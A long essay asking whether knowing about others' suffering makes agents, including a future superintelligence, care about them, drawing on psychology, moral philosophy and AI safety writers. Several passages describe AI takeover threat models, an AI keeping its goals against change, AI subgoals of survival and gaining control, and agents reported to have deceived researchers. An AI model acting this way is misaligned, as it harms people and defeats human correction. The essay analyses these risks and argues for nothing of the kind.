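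Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that a biological explanation can make a patient seem like a system of parts, or like a different sort of person from everyone else. The biological explanations may instead have had no effect, while the life stories increased concern. The life events in the third study included childhood trauma and bereavement, which would make most readers feel sorry for the patient. Lebowitz and Ahn checked that the life stories weren't generally more upsetting, but pity for a bereaved patient would show up as compassion, not as distress. They acknowledge that they can't tell which type of explanation changed the clinicians' feelings, because every patient came with an explanation. They didn't include a group with no explanation because those clinicians would have had less information about the patient.

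So the safest conclusion is that facts about a patient's brain arouse less concern than facts about the patient's life. Similarly, in the doorstep conversations about immigrants, stories about individuals worked and general facts did not. At most 17% of the clinicians invited to each study took part, and nobody observed them with real patients. However, they thought psychotherapy would help less when the explanation was biological, which could affect the treatment they recommend.

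Biological explanations can also make people more lenient. Lebowitz and Ahn, who didn't measure blame themselves, cite a meta-analysis as evidence that such explanations reduce it. They also cite an experiment in which trial judges gave a convict shorter sentences when they read a biological explanation of his psychopathy. But other research they cite links biological explanations to seeing people with mental disorders as dangerous and wanting to keep away from them.

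Rai and colleagues' distinction suggests how both results could be true. A judge decides what an offender deserves, and a faulty brain makes the offender seem less responsible and so less deserving of punishment. Clinicians don't punish patients, so if seeing a patient as a mechanism also makes him seem less like a fellow human being, he loses some of the clinician's sympathy and gets no benefit in return. This is only a guess, because the judges and the clinicians read about different people and answered different questions.

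Knowledge of mechanism seems to be the only kind of knowledge in these cases that lowered concern, and it may have done so only in comparison with a life story. Recognising a victim's mind did little to restrain people who wanted to punish him, though a few personal details did restrain people who only stood to gain. Long acquaintance often brought affection, but the stronger party usually didn't act on it when that meant giving up something important. An employer may know his maid well, like her and wish her no harm, and still underpay her until she is able to leave, strike or take him to court.

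## Can knowledge alone give an agent a motive to care?

Someone who expects knowledge to produce kindness could say that slaveholders, ivory hunters and pork-eaters knew too little, and that an agent who knew everything about another's suffering would be moved to end it. Studies of humans can't refute this, because no human has ever known anyone completely, even if an employer may know her maid well. The claim also covers every possible rational agent, including kinds that don't exist yet, so philosophers have had to assess it by argument.

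The idea that knowledge alone can motivate is at least as old as Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's reading of the *Republic*, in which Plato's philosopher-kings can be trusted with unchecked power because their education has shown them what is good. On this reading, anyone who sees the good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Philosophers today reject a claim this strong, but many still think that some truths give anyone who grasps them at least some motive.

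### Hume's argument

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs alone move nobody. A modern version of the argument has three premises:

1. An agent acts only if it wants something that it expects the action to bring about.
2. A belief is not a want, and cannot produce one without some want that the agent already has.
3. To know that someone is suffering is to have a belief, however detailed and accurate.

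It follows that knowing about someone's suffering moves an agent only if the agent already wants something that the suffering affects.

On Hume's view, knowledge can change how an agent pursues its goals, but it can't by itself give the agent a new final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. A thirsty man who learns that his glass contains petrol stops wanting to drink it, though he still wants a drink. Dairy workers who learned that calm cows give more milk had a reason to be gentler, even if they cared no more about cows than before.

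The main support for the second premise is a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining and then sees a dry street should give up the belief. Someone who wants rain can go on wanting it, and may water the garden instead. We change our beliefs to fit the world, but we try to change the world to fit our desires, so it's hard to see how one state of mind could be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little replies that it could be both if the belief and the desire were about different things. A kind woman may believe that a child's pain ought to stop and, in the same state of mind, want it to stop. If Little is right, belief and desire can be joined in some minds, but they would have to be joined in all minds to guarantee that knowledge makes any agent care.

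Examples don't settle the dispute. Two people may both believe they have a duty to help famine victims, yet only one sends Oxfam a cheque. Hume's opponents can say that the person who doesn't give has stronger competing motives. Russ Shafer-Landau, one of those opponents, imagines a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, and leaves when she discovers that she loves carpentry. Her belief alone seems to have led her to enrol, but a follower of Hume can say that she really wanted to please her parents.

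According to the encyclopedia, Hume's view is probably still dominant. It also describes work by Timothy Schroeder and colleagues, who concluded that the neuroscience of motivation fits Hume's view better than the view that moral beliefs motivate independently of desire. But this evidence is about human brains, and a mind with a different structure might work differently.

### Nagel: other people are equally real

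The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave one of the best-known replies to Hume in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that whenever people act intentionally, we can say they wanted to do what they did. But the desire may result from recognising a reason rather than being its source. A man who will move to Italy next year may start learning Italian now, although he has no particular urge to study. He wants to learn it because he sees that he will need it. If he felt no reason to prepare, Nagel would say he was failing to treat his future as fully real.

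Nagel thought that indifference to other people involves a similar failure. Suppose a man is standing on Anna's foot. She doesn't merely wish he would move, but thinks he has a reason to. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Anna's pain gives the man a reason to move.
2. This can't be just because the pain is Anna's, since she is only one person among others who are equally real.
3. So anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to help end it.
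4. A rational agent that recognises a reason to do something will be moved to do it, at least to some extent.

An egoist can reject the first step. She may say that everyone has a reason to end their own pain, so Anna has a reason to push the man away but he has no reason to move. She denies that one person's reasons are automatically reasons for others, but she applies this to everybody alike and doesn't think she is the only real person. Nagel later accepted that some reasons need not be shared, but he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

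The argument is harder still to extend to machines. It starts with a creature that minds its own pain and thinks others should mind it too, then requires that creature to be consistent. A system that has no pain, or never considers what it has reason to do, has no such judgement to extend to others. It could know that Anna is as real as any other object in the room and still have no motive to move off her foot.

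### The amoralist

Another route from knowledge to motive goes through moral judgement. Moral internalism is the claim that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved, at least a little, against doing it. Leonard Dung sets out how this might apply to AI in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, drawing on an argument by Olle Häggström:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a view that philosophers call moral realism.
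2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Whoever sincerely judges that they ought to do something is moved to do it.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence would be moved to do what is right. Philosophers take these premises seriously. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, as Dung notes.

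The standard objection is the amoralist, someone who knows what is wrong but doesn't care. She might write excellent papers on ethics and give friends sound moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it herself. Internalists usually reply that she isn't making real moral judgements. On their view, when she calls theft "wrong", either she means only that other people call it wrong, or she hasn't fully grasped the concept.

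This reply may save internalism, but Dung points out that it offers no protection from an AI. If a superintelligence said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone would still be dead. The reply also weakens the second premise. If making a moral judgement requires the right motive, we can't assume that a superintelligence will make moral judgements just because it reasons very well, and we would first need to know what motivates it.

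Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates people who are "practically rational" or psychologically normal. Even this may be too strong, since a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor might stop feeling moved to help, and so stop helping, while still thinking she ought to continue, without being irrational or ill. Such cases have led some internalists to require only that a moral judgement be suitably connected to others that do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier ones. Adina Roskies argues that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the weaker view is trivial. The view also might not apply to an AI, which might not be psychologically normal in the relevant sense.

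Roskies thinks some real people are amoralists, who make moral judgements without being motivated by them. Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, can reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act on their judgements. They also lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli, which she takes as a sign that their judgements don't motivate them. Her critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts or be using moral words without fully meaning them. The missing skin response is also only indirect evidence that the patients lack motivation.

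Even if internalism is true, it doesn't guarantee much restraint. Contemporary internalists accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation. An AI could be slightly reluctant to take the land people live on and still take it because its desire for the land is stronger.

### Pearce: feeling the pain from inside

Perhaps these arguments fail because they treat knowledge of suffering as something one could write down. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) grants that sociopaths know about their victims' suffering but don't care about it. But he thinks they understand that suffering only in part, because they don't represent what it is like for the victim. In his view, a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would understand every point of view from the inside, and so could not be indifferent.

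Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people who see someone else hurt may feel a stab of pain themselves. He argues that nobody who felt others' pain as their own could wantonly hurt them. He imagines a superintelligence with a much more powerful version of this ability, and without the human limitations that stop synaesthetes from acting for the good of all.

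The argument moves from representing a pain to having it, and from having it to wanting to end it in someone else, but these are three different things. An anaesthetist can represent the pain an incision would cause, including which nerves would carry it and how the patient would react, without feeling any of it. Pearce could answer that the anaesthetist doesn't know what the pain is like. But a person can know even that without being in pain. A woman who broke her leg ten years ago may remember very well what the pain was like, though her leg doesn't hurt now.

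A superintelligence might also do without this knowledge. To manipulate people, it would need to predict what they will do when they are in pain, but it might do that with a detailed model of their brains. Pearce can call its understanding incomplete, but it could be just as powerful without the missing part. The website Qualia Computing republished the passage in 2019 as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument depends on an AI modeling others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, as humans do. The site accepted in its reply that an AI without consciousness could still take over the world.

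Even an AI that felt what its victims feel might end its own distress without helping them, perhaps by switching off the connection, much as a person might walk away from an upsetting sight. To want to end the victim's pain, it would need empathic concern, which the argument was supposed to explain. And if the AI couldn't switch the feeling off, it might still put up with it to reach another goal, as marathon runners put up with sore legs.

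Pearce might reply that such an AI would be making a mistake by giving its own goals special weight. He regards self-centredness as a delusion that evolution favoured, in which the world seems to revolve around oneself. But a mother who feeds her own daughter first needn't be deluded. She can know that other children get just as hungry and still care more about her own. If her preference is irrational, a further argument has to show why, and Nagel's argument ran into trouble at the same point.

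Pearce's conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds. He doesn't think today's digital computers are conscious, and he warns that an unconscious AI might fill the world with bliss or misery without any idea of what it was doing. He doesn't expect even a benevolent superintelligence to favour humans. He doubts it would want "omnivorous killer apes" around in their present form, and suggests it might rebuild a person's matter into a "blissful smart angel". Some people would consider that a kindness, but others would regard being replaced in this way as being killed.

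### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper that many arguments about dangerous AI rely on. He claims only that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

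Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how narrow this definition is. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and he may be right. But the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and this is the kind of brilliance that would make an AI powerful.

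The thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Bostrom gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs motivate agents by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, it might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing quite like our beliefs and desires.

One argument for the thesis starts from the fact that people can pursue almost any goal if paid enough. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a man who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed his family. He keeps making the cubes even though they are boring. The calculations he uses to work out how to make them could directly control another mind's actions, with no family to feed and no further purpose.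 Such a mind might do very well in a written ethics exam, but it would choose its actions by how many cubes they produced.

This suggests that an uncaring superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system couldn't hold very complex goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that the possible designs include kind AIs as well as ones that make paperclips. The thesis therefore contradicts both the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness and the claim that it rules kindness out.

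### Would an AI recognise that people matter?

In *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not recognize people's worth "in a sense that moves it to act". They compare the AI to people who study evolutionary biology. Those people understand that the process that created them favoured whatever spread genes, but they don't feel obliged to donate to every sperm or egg bank they can find.

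The comparison works against the idea that an AI must adopt its makers' aims once it understands them, but less well against a moral realist, who never claimed that spreading genes was worthwhile. The realist thinks human worth is a real reason to act, and that not responding to it is a failure of reason. To answer the realist, Yudkowsky and Soares need Bostrom's further point that an agent could fail in this way and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

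An AI clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to know what its makers meant, but that knowledge wouldn't give it a motive to comply. In stories, a genie that grants a wish disastrously is usually stupid or malicious. A genie could also understand the wish perfectly and have no interest in what the wisher meant. Telling an AI to do what people really mean helps only if it already has the goal of doing so. Its makers have to supply that goal before the superintelligence exists, so they can't ask it for help.

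This worry is greatest if programmers must write an AI's goals by hand before the AI understands anything. If a system learns what people mean while its goals are still forming, its makers may be able to use that understanding to shape the goals. They would still have to do that work, because understanding alone wouldn't give the system the goals they want.

Once an AI has a goal, it has a reason to keep it. A paperclip-making AI that came to value people instead would make fewer paperclips, so the change would be a loss by its current standards. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become motivated by compassion. Learning about suffering might well deepen that agent's concern, because its makers or upbringing had already given it a reason to change.

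### Philosophers who expect agreement

Followers of Immanuel Kant, unlike Hume's, think that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, and that rational beings who learn more will come to want the same things. Oxford University Press describes one way this might happen. Almost any agent wants knowledge because it is useful, and in trying to understand the universe fully, a superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that transforms its desires. But that purpose might not include us. Even an AI carefully designed to be friendly might discover that humans don't matter and reluctantly set them aside.

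*Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. This claim depends on the word "genuine", just as the internalists' claim depends on "sincere". An AI that ignored morality wouldn't count as a genuine moral agent, but it could be just as dangerous.

Other philosophers think that intelligence and morality are connected in practice. As Dung reports, Müller and Cannon (2022) argue that if humans can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Dung accepts this but replies that a superintelligence may have no motive to act on the answer. Humans sometimes revise even their deepest aims, but Dung suggests that AI may differ from us in this respect.

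Peter Railton suggests, more modestly, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If so, removing a highly intelligent system's ability to respond to what matters morally would also damage its ability to respond to evidence. On this view, an uncaring superintelligence is possible but unlikely to arise by default. Similarly, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But a connection between the two needn't favour kindness, as with a tiger, whose intelligence and values evolved together and make it good at killing deer.

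For this to be a reason to expect kindness, its supporters would have to show that a system must care about others to gain some ability that makes it powerful. For example, they might show that no system can learn to predict people well unless it first wants things to go well for them. It wouldn't be enough to show that an intelligent system can reason about ethics, or that a kind system would understand people better in some special sense.

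Those who fear an uncaring AI must show that one is possible, but they also need evidence about which goals training is likely to produce. Dung offers some from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its trainers specify. Such systems can become very good at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some that were meant to play a video game went round in circles indefinitely because that earned points. But a game requires far fewer abilities than running a company or a laboratory, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the full range of real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward.

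## Would the human evidence carry over to a more capable AI?

Philosophical argument can't show that an AI must care about people once it understands them, but it can't show that an AI won't. Many who hope for kindness reason from how humans behave. Spelled out, their argument has five premises:

1. Humans who learn more about another being become more concerned about it.
2. The knowledge itself causes this, and not something that usually comes with it.
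3. Whatever turns knowledge into concern in humans would also exist in the AI.
4. The AI's concern would be strong enough to outweigh its competing aims.
5. It would be a kind of concern that people want.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). If the argument fails, an AI might still be kind for another reason, such as good training.

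### Facts, fear and goodwill

There is some evidence that people care more about others when they know more about them. People object more to eating an animal after reading that it feels pain, and they said they were less willing to break a stranger's thumb for money when they knew his name and a few traits. But they already thought that suffering was a reason not to harm someone, and they gave up nothing by answering as they did. For knowledge to have the same effect on an AI, the AI would also have to treat suffering as a reason not to cause harm, and have little to lose.

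The AI would also have to lack relevant facts. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model has processed many descriptions of pain and grief before anyone uses it. If knowing that people suffer were enough to make an AI care, it should show concern early. A superintelligence would learn much more about how human brains produce pain, but clinicians showed slightly less concern with that kind of knowledge than with a patient's life story.

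Knowledge is less likely than reduced anxiety or empathy to be the main reason people become more tolerant of other groups. In research on contact between groups, both were much more closely linked to tolerance than factual knowledge was, and stories about individuals changed voters' attitudes when facts about immigrants did not. An AI may not fear people in the first place. Contact research is also mostly about hostility. When a man stops being afraid of his foreign neighbours, he can treat them with the goodwill he already has for other people. If an AI has no such goodwill, removing its hostility would leave it indifferent. So if knowledge helps humans mainly by removing obstacles to concern they already have, it would help an AI in the same way only if the AI already had that concern.

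### Sutskever's shared circuit

A capable AI might develop the human mechanism for empathy if Ilya Sutskever is right that the most efficient way to model others is with the same circuit one uses to model oneself. He made this remark about empathy for animals in his 2025 interview with Patel, where he also said that companies should aim to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this may be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient.

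For this to produce kindness, an AI would need something like pain or disappointment of its own, and it would have to use the machinery behind those feelings to predict people. That is efficient only if the AI and people are alike. A boy can guess how his brother feels by imagining himself in his brother's place, but a beekeeper who wants to know when her bees will swarm learns more by studying bees than by imagining herself as one. An AI that has never been hungry and can run as a thousand copies might predict people more accurately from records of what they do. Even if it did use the same machinery, the result might be distress that it could switch off, rather than a wish to help.

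Language models may fit Sutskever's idea better than this suggests, because they learn in the opposite order from children. A child has feelings first and later uses them to understand other people. A language model first learns to predict what people write, and developers then train it to answer as a particular character. The character's behaviour probably draws on what the model learned about people, so the model's representations of itself and of others may overlap even though it has never had a human body. Researchers have begun to test whether increasing this overlap changes what a model does.

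But humans presumably have the circuit Sutskever describes, and most of them eat pigs. He concedes that some would say human empathy for animals isn't strong enough. He thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first very powerful systems care about sentient life, but he says this concern "needs to be achieved."

### Can an AI do the same work without the feeling?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the similar hope that a clever enough AI would truly understand other beings' pain and therefore care about them. They reply that a feeling may be useful to humans without being the only way to get the same result. Their main example is curiosity. People and raccoons investigate things because they feel curious, but an AI could calculate how much better it can expect to do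 if it finds something out, which is called the value of information.

Suppose an AI notices a discoloured patch of soil, and in its experience one such patch in a hundred hides something worth $1,000. Digging brings in $10 on average, so the AI should dig if that costs $5 but not if it costs $20. It can also allow for discoveries that turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways, by checking how often that has happened before. It doesn't need to enjoy finding things out. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could likewise do without friendship, honour and most other human feelings. It might understand that curiosity is delightful and still not want it, just as few people would take a drug that made them love opening car doors.

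This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must have human feelings to be capable, but it is a weaker guide to what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a language model might come to want some useful things for their own sake, as humans did, but they expect that an AI with a drive like curiosity might later replace it with a more efficient calculation. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep the drive. Likewise, an AI that wanted people to be well would see giving up its concern for them as a loss, whereas one that was nice only to get results would stop when something else worked better.

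### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk's argument relies on curiosity rather than empathy. He said in 2023 that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that his company xAI wants its AI, Grok, to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that aim has to exist and keep intelligence going, and that it will want to see what becomes of humanity. He finds Mars "kind of boring" compared with Earth because it is mostly rocks. Eliminating people, he said, would only slightly increase the number of robots, and the AI would lose what it could have learned from watching humanity develop.

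Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. Patel also pointed out that Nazi and Soviet physicists had sought the truth about nature, and that nobody would want them to become ever more powerful. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, and gave the example of Wernher von Braun, who he said had wanted only to go to the moon. Even if that is true, von Braun's curiosity about space didn't protect the people of London from his rockets.

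Patel then asked whether humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that some other use of our matter and energy would almost always be more fascinating. Musk answered Patel that variety matters as well as quantity, so humanity adds more than a few extra robots of the same kind would. That answer works if the AI would build only one kind of robot, but, as Patel said, it could build a million kinds.

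Musk said of all this that "these things are only probabilities," and he accepted that an AI might not keep to its mission. He also doesn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than they are. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But in the interview, Musk called himself "very pro-human" and said he wants to make sure that humans come along for the ride.

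### The zoo and the laboratory

Even if Musk is right that an AI would find people interesting, it might not care how their lives went. A zoologist fascinated by a rare frog may learn the most about it by killing and preserving it. If she cared about the frog's welfare, she would want its life to go well even if she learned nothing more from it.

Suffering can be at least as informative as contentment. Laboratories give mice diseases to study those diseases, and a researcher studying how monkeys respond to loss needs monkeys that have experienced it. Curiosity about grief would give an AI a reason to observe bereaved people, but not to comfort them unless it was also curious about the effects of comfort.

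An AI interested in humans may also need only a few of them. Copenhagen Zoo wanted a healthy giraffe population and killed Marius because his genes were already common in it. If another identical robot adds little of interest, as Musk says, then another person living a fairly ordinary life also adds little after the first few million people. An AI might even be satisfied with a record. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that values its own history and therefore preserves human brains in amber or records the positions of our atoms.

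An AI can also lose interest in what it studies. In another of their examples, a superintelligence wants only to eat the tastiest cheesecake. It spends a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, then turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and never tries anything new. An AI that studied people only because the information was useful would similarly stop studying them once it had learned enough.

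In the same interview, Musk speculates that we may be living in a simulation, and that whoever runs it would end it if it became boring. People would then have good reason to be entertaining, because their survival would depend on the operator's interest. But a war might hold that interest as well as peace would.

Beings would still be better off if an AI found them interesting than if it found them worthless. Zoos have kept a few species alive after they died out in the wild, and naturalists often grow fond of the animals they watch. But naturalists tend to like animals before they start studying them, and they are capable of affection. An AI would also need that capacity to grow fond of what it studies, and curiosity alone wouldn't supply it.

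### Could human writing pass on human concern?

An AI might learn concern for others from the same human writing that gives it its knowledge. That writing is full of people looking after each other, and after a model has learned to imitate it, developers reward the answers that people approve of. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that learning to imitate kind people while being rewarded for at least appearing kind seems about as likely to produce kindness as whatever produced it in humans.

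If so, the AI's knowledge and concern would have a common cause, as with the nature reserve that both teaches its staff about bats and dismisses anyone who disturbs a roost. The AI would treat people well, but not because it knew them well. That would be good news for anyone worried about the future, but it wouldn't support the claim that a system will care more as it learns more.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they don't think it helps much. They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with typing errors than the works of Shakespeare, but astronomically unlikely to produce either. The comparison seems unfair, because monkeys type at random, while training repeatedly pushes a model towards things that people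 wrote or approved of.

Their better reason is that a model learns about the word "kindness" because this helps it predict text, and knowing how people use a word is different from wanting what it stands for. People have also written a great deal about cruelty, so a model that can continue a nurse's diary can probably continue a torturer's memoirs. Imitation alone doesn't determine which of the two it will act like. Later training would have to give the model the nurse's concern as well as her manner of speaking.

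### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that led to modern AI, thinks developers will have to build concern for people into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI agents would quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He therefore wants companies to give AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". According to *Entrepreneur*, he didn't know how to do this technically.

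Hinton's example suggests that concern can come before knowledge. A mother usually cares about her newborn son even though she knows very little about his mind, and because she cares, she learns which cry means hunger. On this view, an AI with an instinct to care for people would learn about them in order to look after them, while an AI without it might learn just as much for other purposes.

Hinton does think that understanding helps if an AI already cares about people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A very smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live in a better world, but it would act on this only if it wanted to do what they meant. Hinton said that more intelligence might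 make people safer if an AI's main concern were human well-being, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". As evidence, he cited AI agents that were given a software flaw to exploit and also worked together to deceive the researchers.

An instinct that developers build into an AI might not last. *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton questioned whether it would survive in a system that can rewrite its own code. A year earlier he had been more hopeful, saying that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. That is plausible if the AI really has the instinct, but an AI that only behaves as though it does has no instinct to preserve.

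### How much concern would be enough?

Even if an AI had some concern, it might have stronger aims. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could use the energy in living things, it might block out the sun to collect sunlight, and it would want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

Christiano, replying in the comments, largely agreed that complete indifference would be dangerous but thought that even a tiny amount of concern could save us. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its available resources by killing everyone. Humans spend a larger share than that on many things they care little about. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and people would pay far more than that to preserve the environment or to honour gods they don't really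 believe in.

A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose an AI values having all the resources it can reach at 1 and humanity's survival at an additional *w*, and sparing people means giving up a fraction *c* of the resources. Taking everything is worth 1 to the AI and sparing people is worth 1 − *c* + *w*, so it will spare them whenever *w* is larger than *c*. If *c* is a billionth, an AI that values humanity's survival at only a millionth will still spare people, because *w* is a thousand times *c*.

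But *c* may not always be so small. If the AI is fighting another AI, and leaving people alone raises its chance of losing everything by one percentage point, then *c* is about 0.01, and the same AI cares ten thousand times too little. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also worries about weaker systems that might kill many people to win control, and he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

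The human evidence gives some support to both sides. People care a little about many creatures they will never meet, but that concern often fades when it requires a sacrifice, as Swedish hunters' goodwill towards wolves seems to have done once wolves settled in their hunting forests. An AI's slight concern for people would protect them only if sparing them never required a large sacrifice, or if the AI cared enough to make one. The most dangerous time would probably be the struggle for control, before the AI had plenty of resources.

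Soares replied that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. This doesn't reassure him, because he expects such an AI to build an improved copy of humanity rather than keep the original.

### What kind of concern?

Yudkowsky and Soares develop that worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an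 AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

Christiano answered that someone who wants to help others will normally try something else if he sees that they hate his proposal, and can leave them alone if he can't tell what they want. Soares replied that people might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start.

Christiano's answer describes the way considerate people treat other adults. But people are less respectful of beings they think they understand better than those beings understand themselves. Even a vet who is very fond of cats will neuter one without considering whether it would agree. So the AI would need to care about people's choices as well as their health and happiness. Hinton's comparison has the same difficulty. A good mother overrules her two-year-old several times a day, but she also wants him to grow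 up and make his own decisions. Compared with a superintelligence, people would always be like young children. Hinton expects that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that would be the way to get things done.

An AI's concern for all sentient life might leave people with little say. Patel told Sutskever that there may eventually be trillions or quadrillions of sentient AIs. Eight billion humans would be 0.8% of a population of a trillion, and 0.0008% of a quadrillion. An equal share of resources per head could still be generous. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so 0.0008% of that output would be thousands of times more than Earth receives now. But an AI that wanted the most total welfare might give everything to minds that need less to be happy. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best aim, and said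 it would help if the power of the strongest systems were somehow capped.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody would have to write down every human value. In principle, developers could build an AI that wants to do what people mean and lets them correct it, but they don't think current training methods can achieve this.

### Humans and other animals

Humans are the only species that has had so much power over others while also being able to study them. Knowledge of animals has grown enormously in the last hundred years, and few animal behaviour researchers now doubt that other primates have emotions. Animals have also gained legal protections, such as the European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, in force since 2012.

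Over the same period, farmers moved most chickens and many pigs indoors. In 1961, the first year in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's data, people slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for food. They now slaughter more than 80 billion a year, about nine in ten of them chickens. The human population grew from about 3 billion to about 8 billion, so the number of animals slaughtered per person each year rose from fewer than three to about ten. Meat per person only about doubled. The number of animals rose faster partly because people switched to smaller ones, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

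These figures are strong evidence against the idea that a species will reliably stop using others once it understands them. People know far more about chickens than they did in 1961, and they kill more than ten times as many. The figures don't show that knowledge made anyone crueller, since people also became richer and science made it cheaper to raise animals indoors. Without the research on animal minds, the cages might have been even smaller.

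The chimpanzees that Musk mentioned have done better, but not well. They have reserves, and in 2015 the US government's medical research agency decided to retire its remaining research chimpanzees. Four years earlier, an expert panel had found that most research on them was unnecessary, so ending it required little sacrifice. In Africa, people still hunt chimpanzees and clear their forests, and the species is endangered, though hardly anyone wants it to die out.

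Which animals are the best comparison for future humans depends on what an AI would want from us. People farm chickens because chickens are useful, but a superintelligence might have no use for us. It would then have no reason to farm us, but it would also have one less reason to keep us alive. Soares compares this to what happened to horses after the invention of the car. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. He points out that the remaining horses are there because some people like horses. Wild animals in a forest that someone wants to plough up are in a worse position, because they are in the way.

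### An agent made by those it should care for

Humans choose how to train an AI, whereas chickens had no part in making humans. As Christiano points out, evolution made no deliberate effort to make humans kind. Nothing selected people for kindness to chickens in particular, yet they still care about chickens a little. Developers can directly reward an AI for kindness to people, and can test early versions and correct them. People can also say what they want in words, which pigs can't do. Frederick Douglass, for example, wrote an autobiography that turned readers against slavery.

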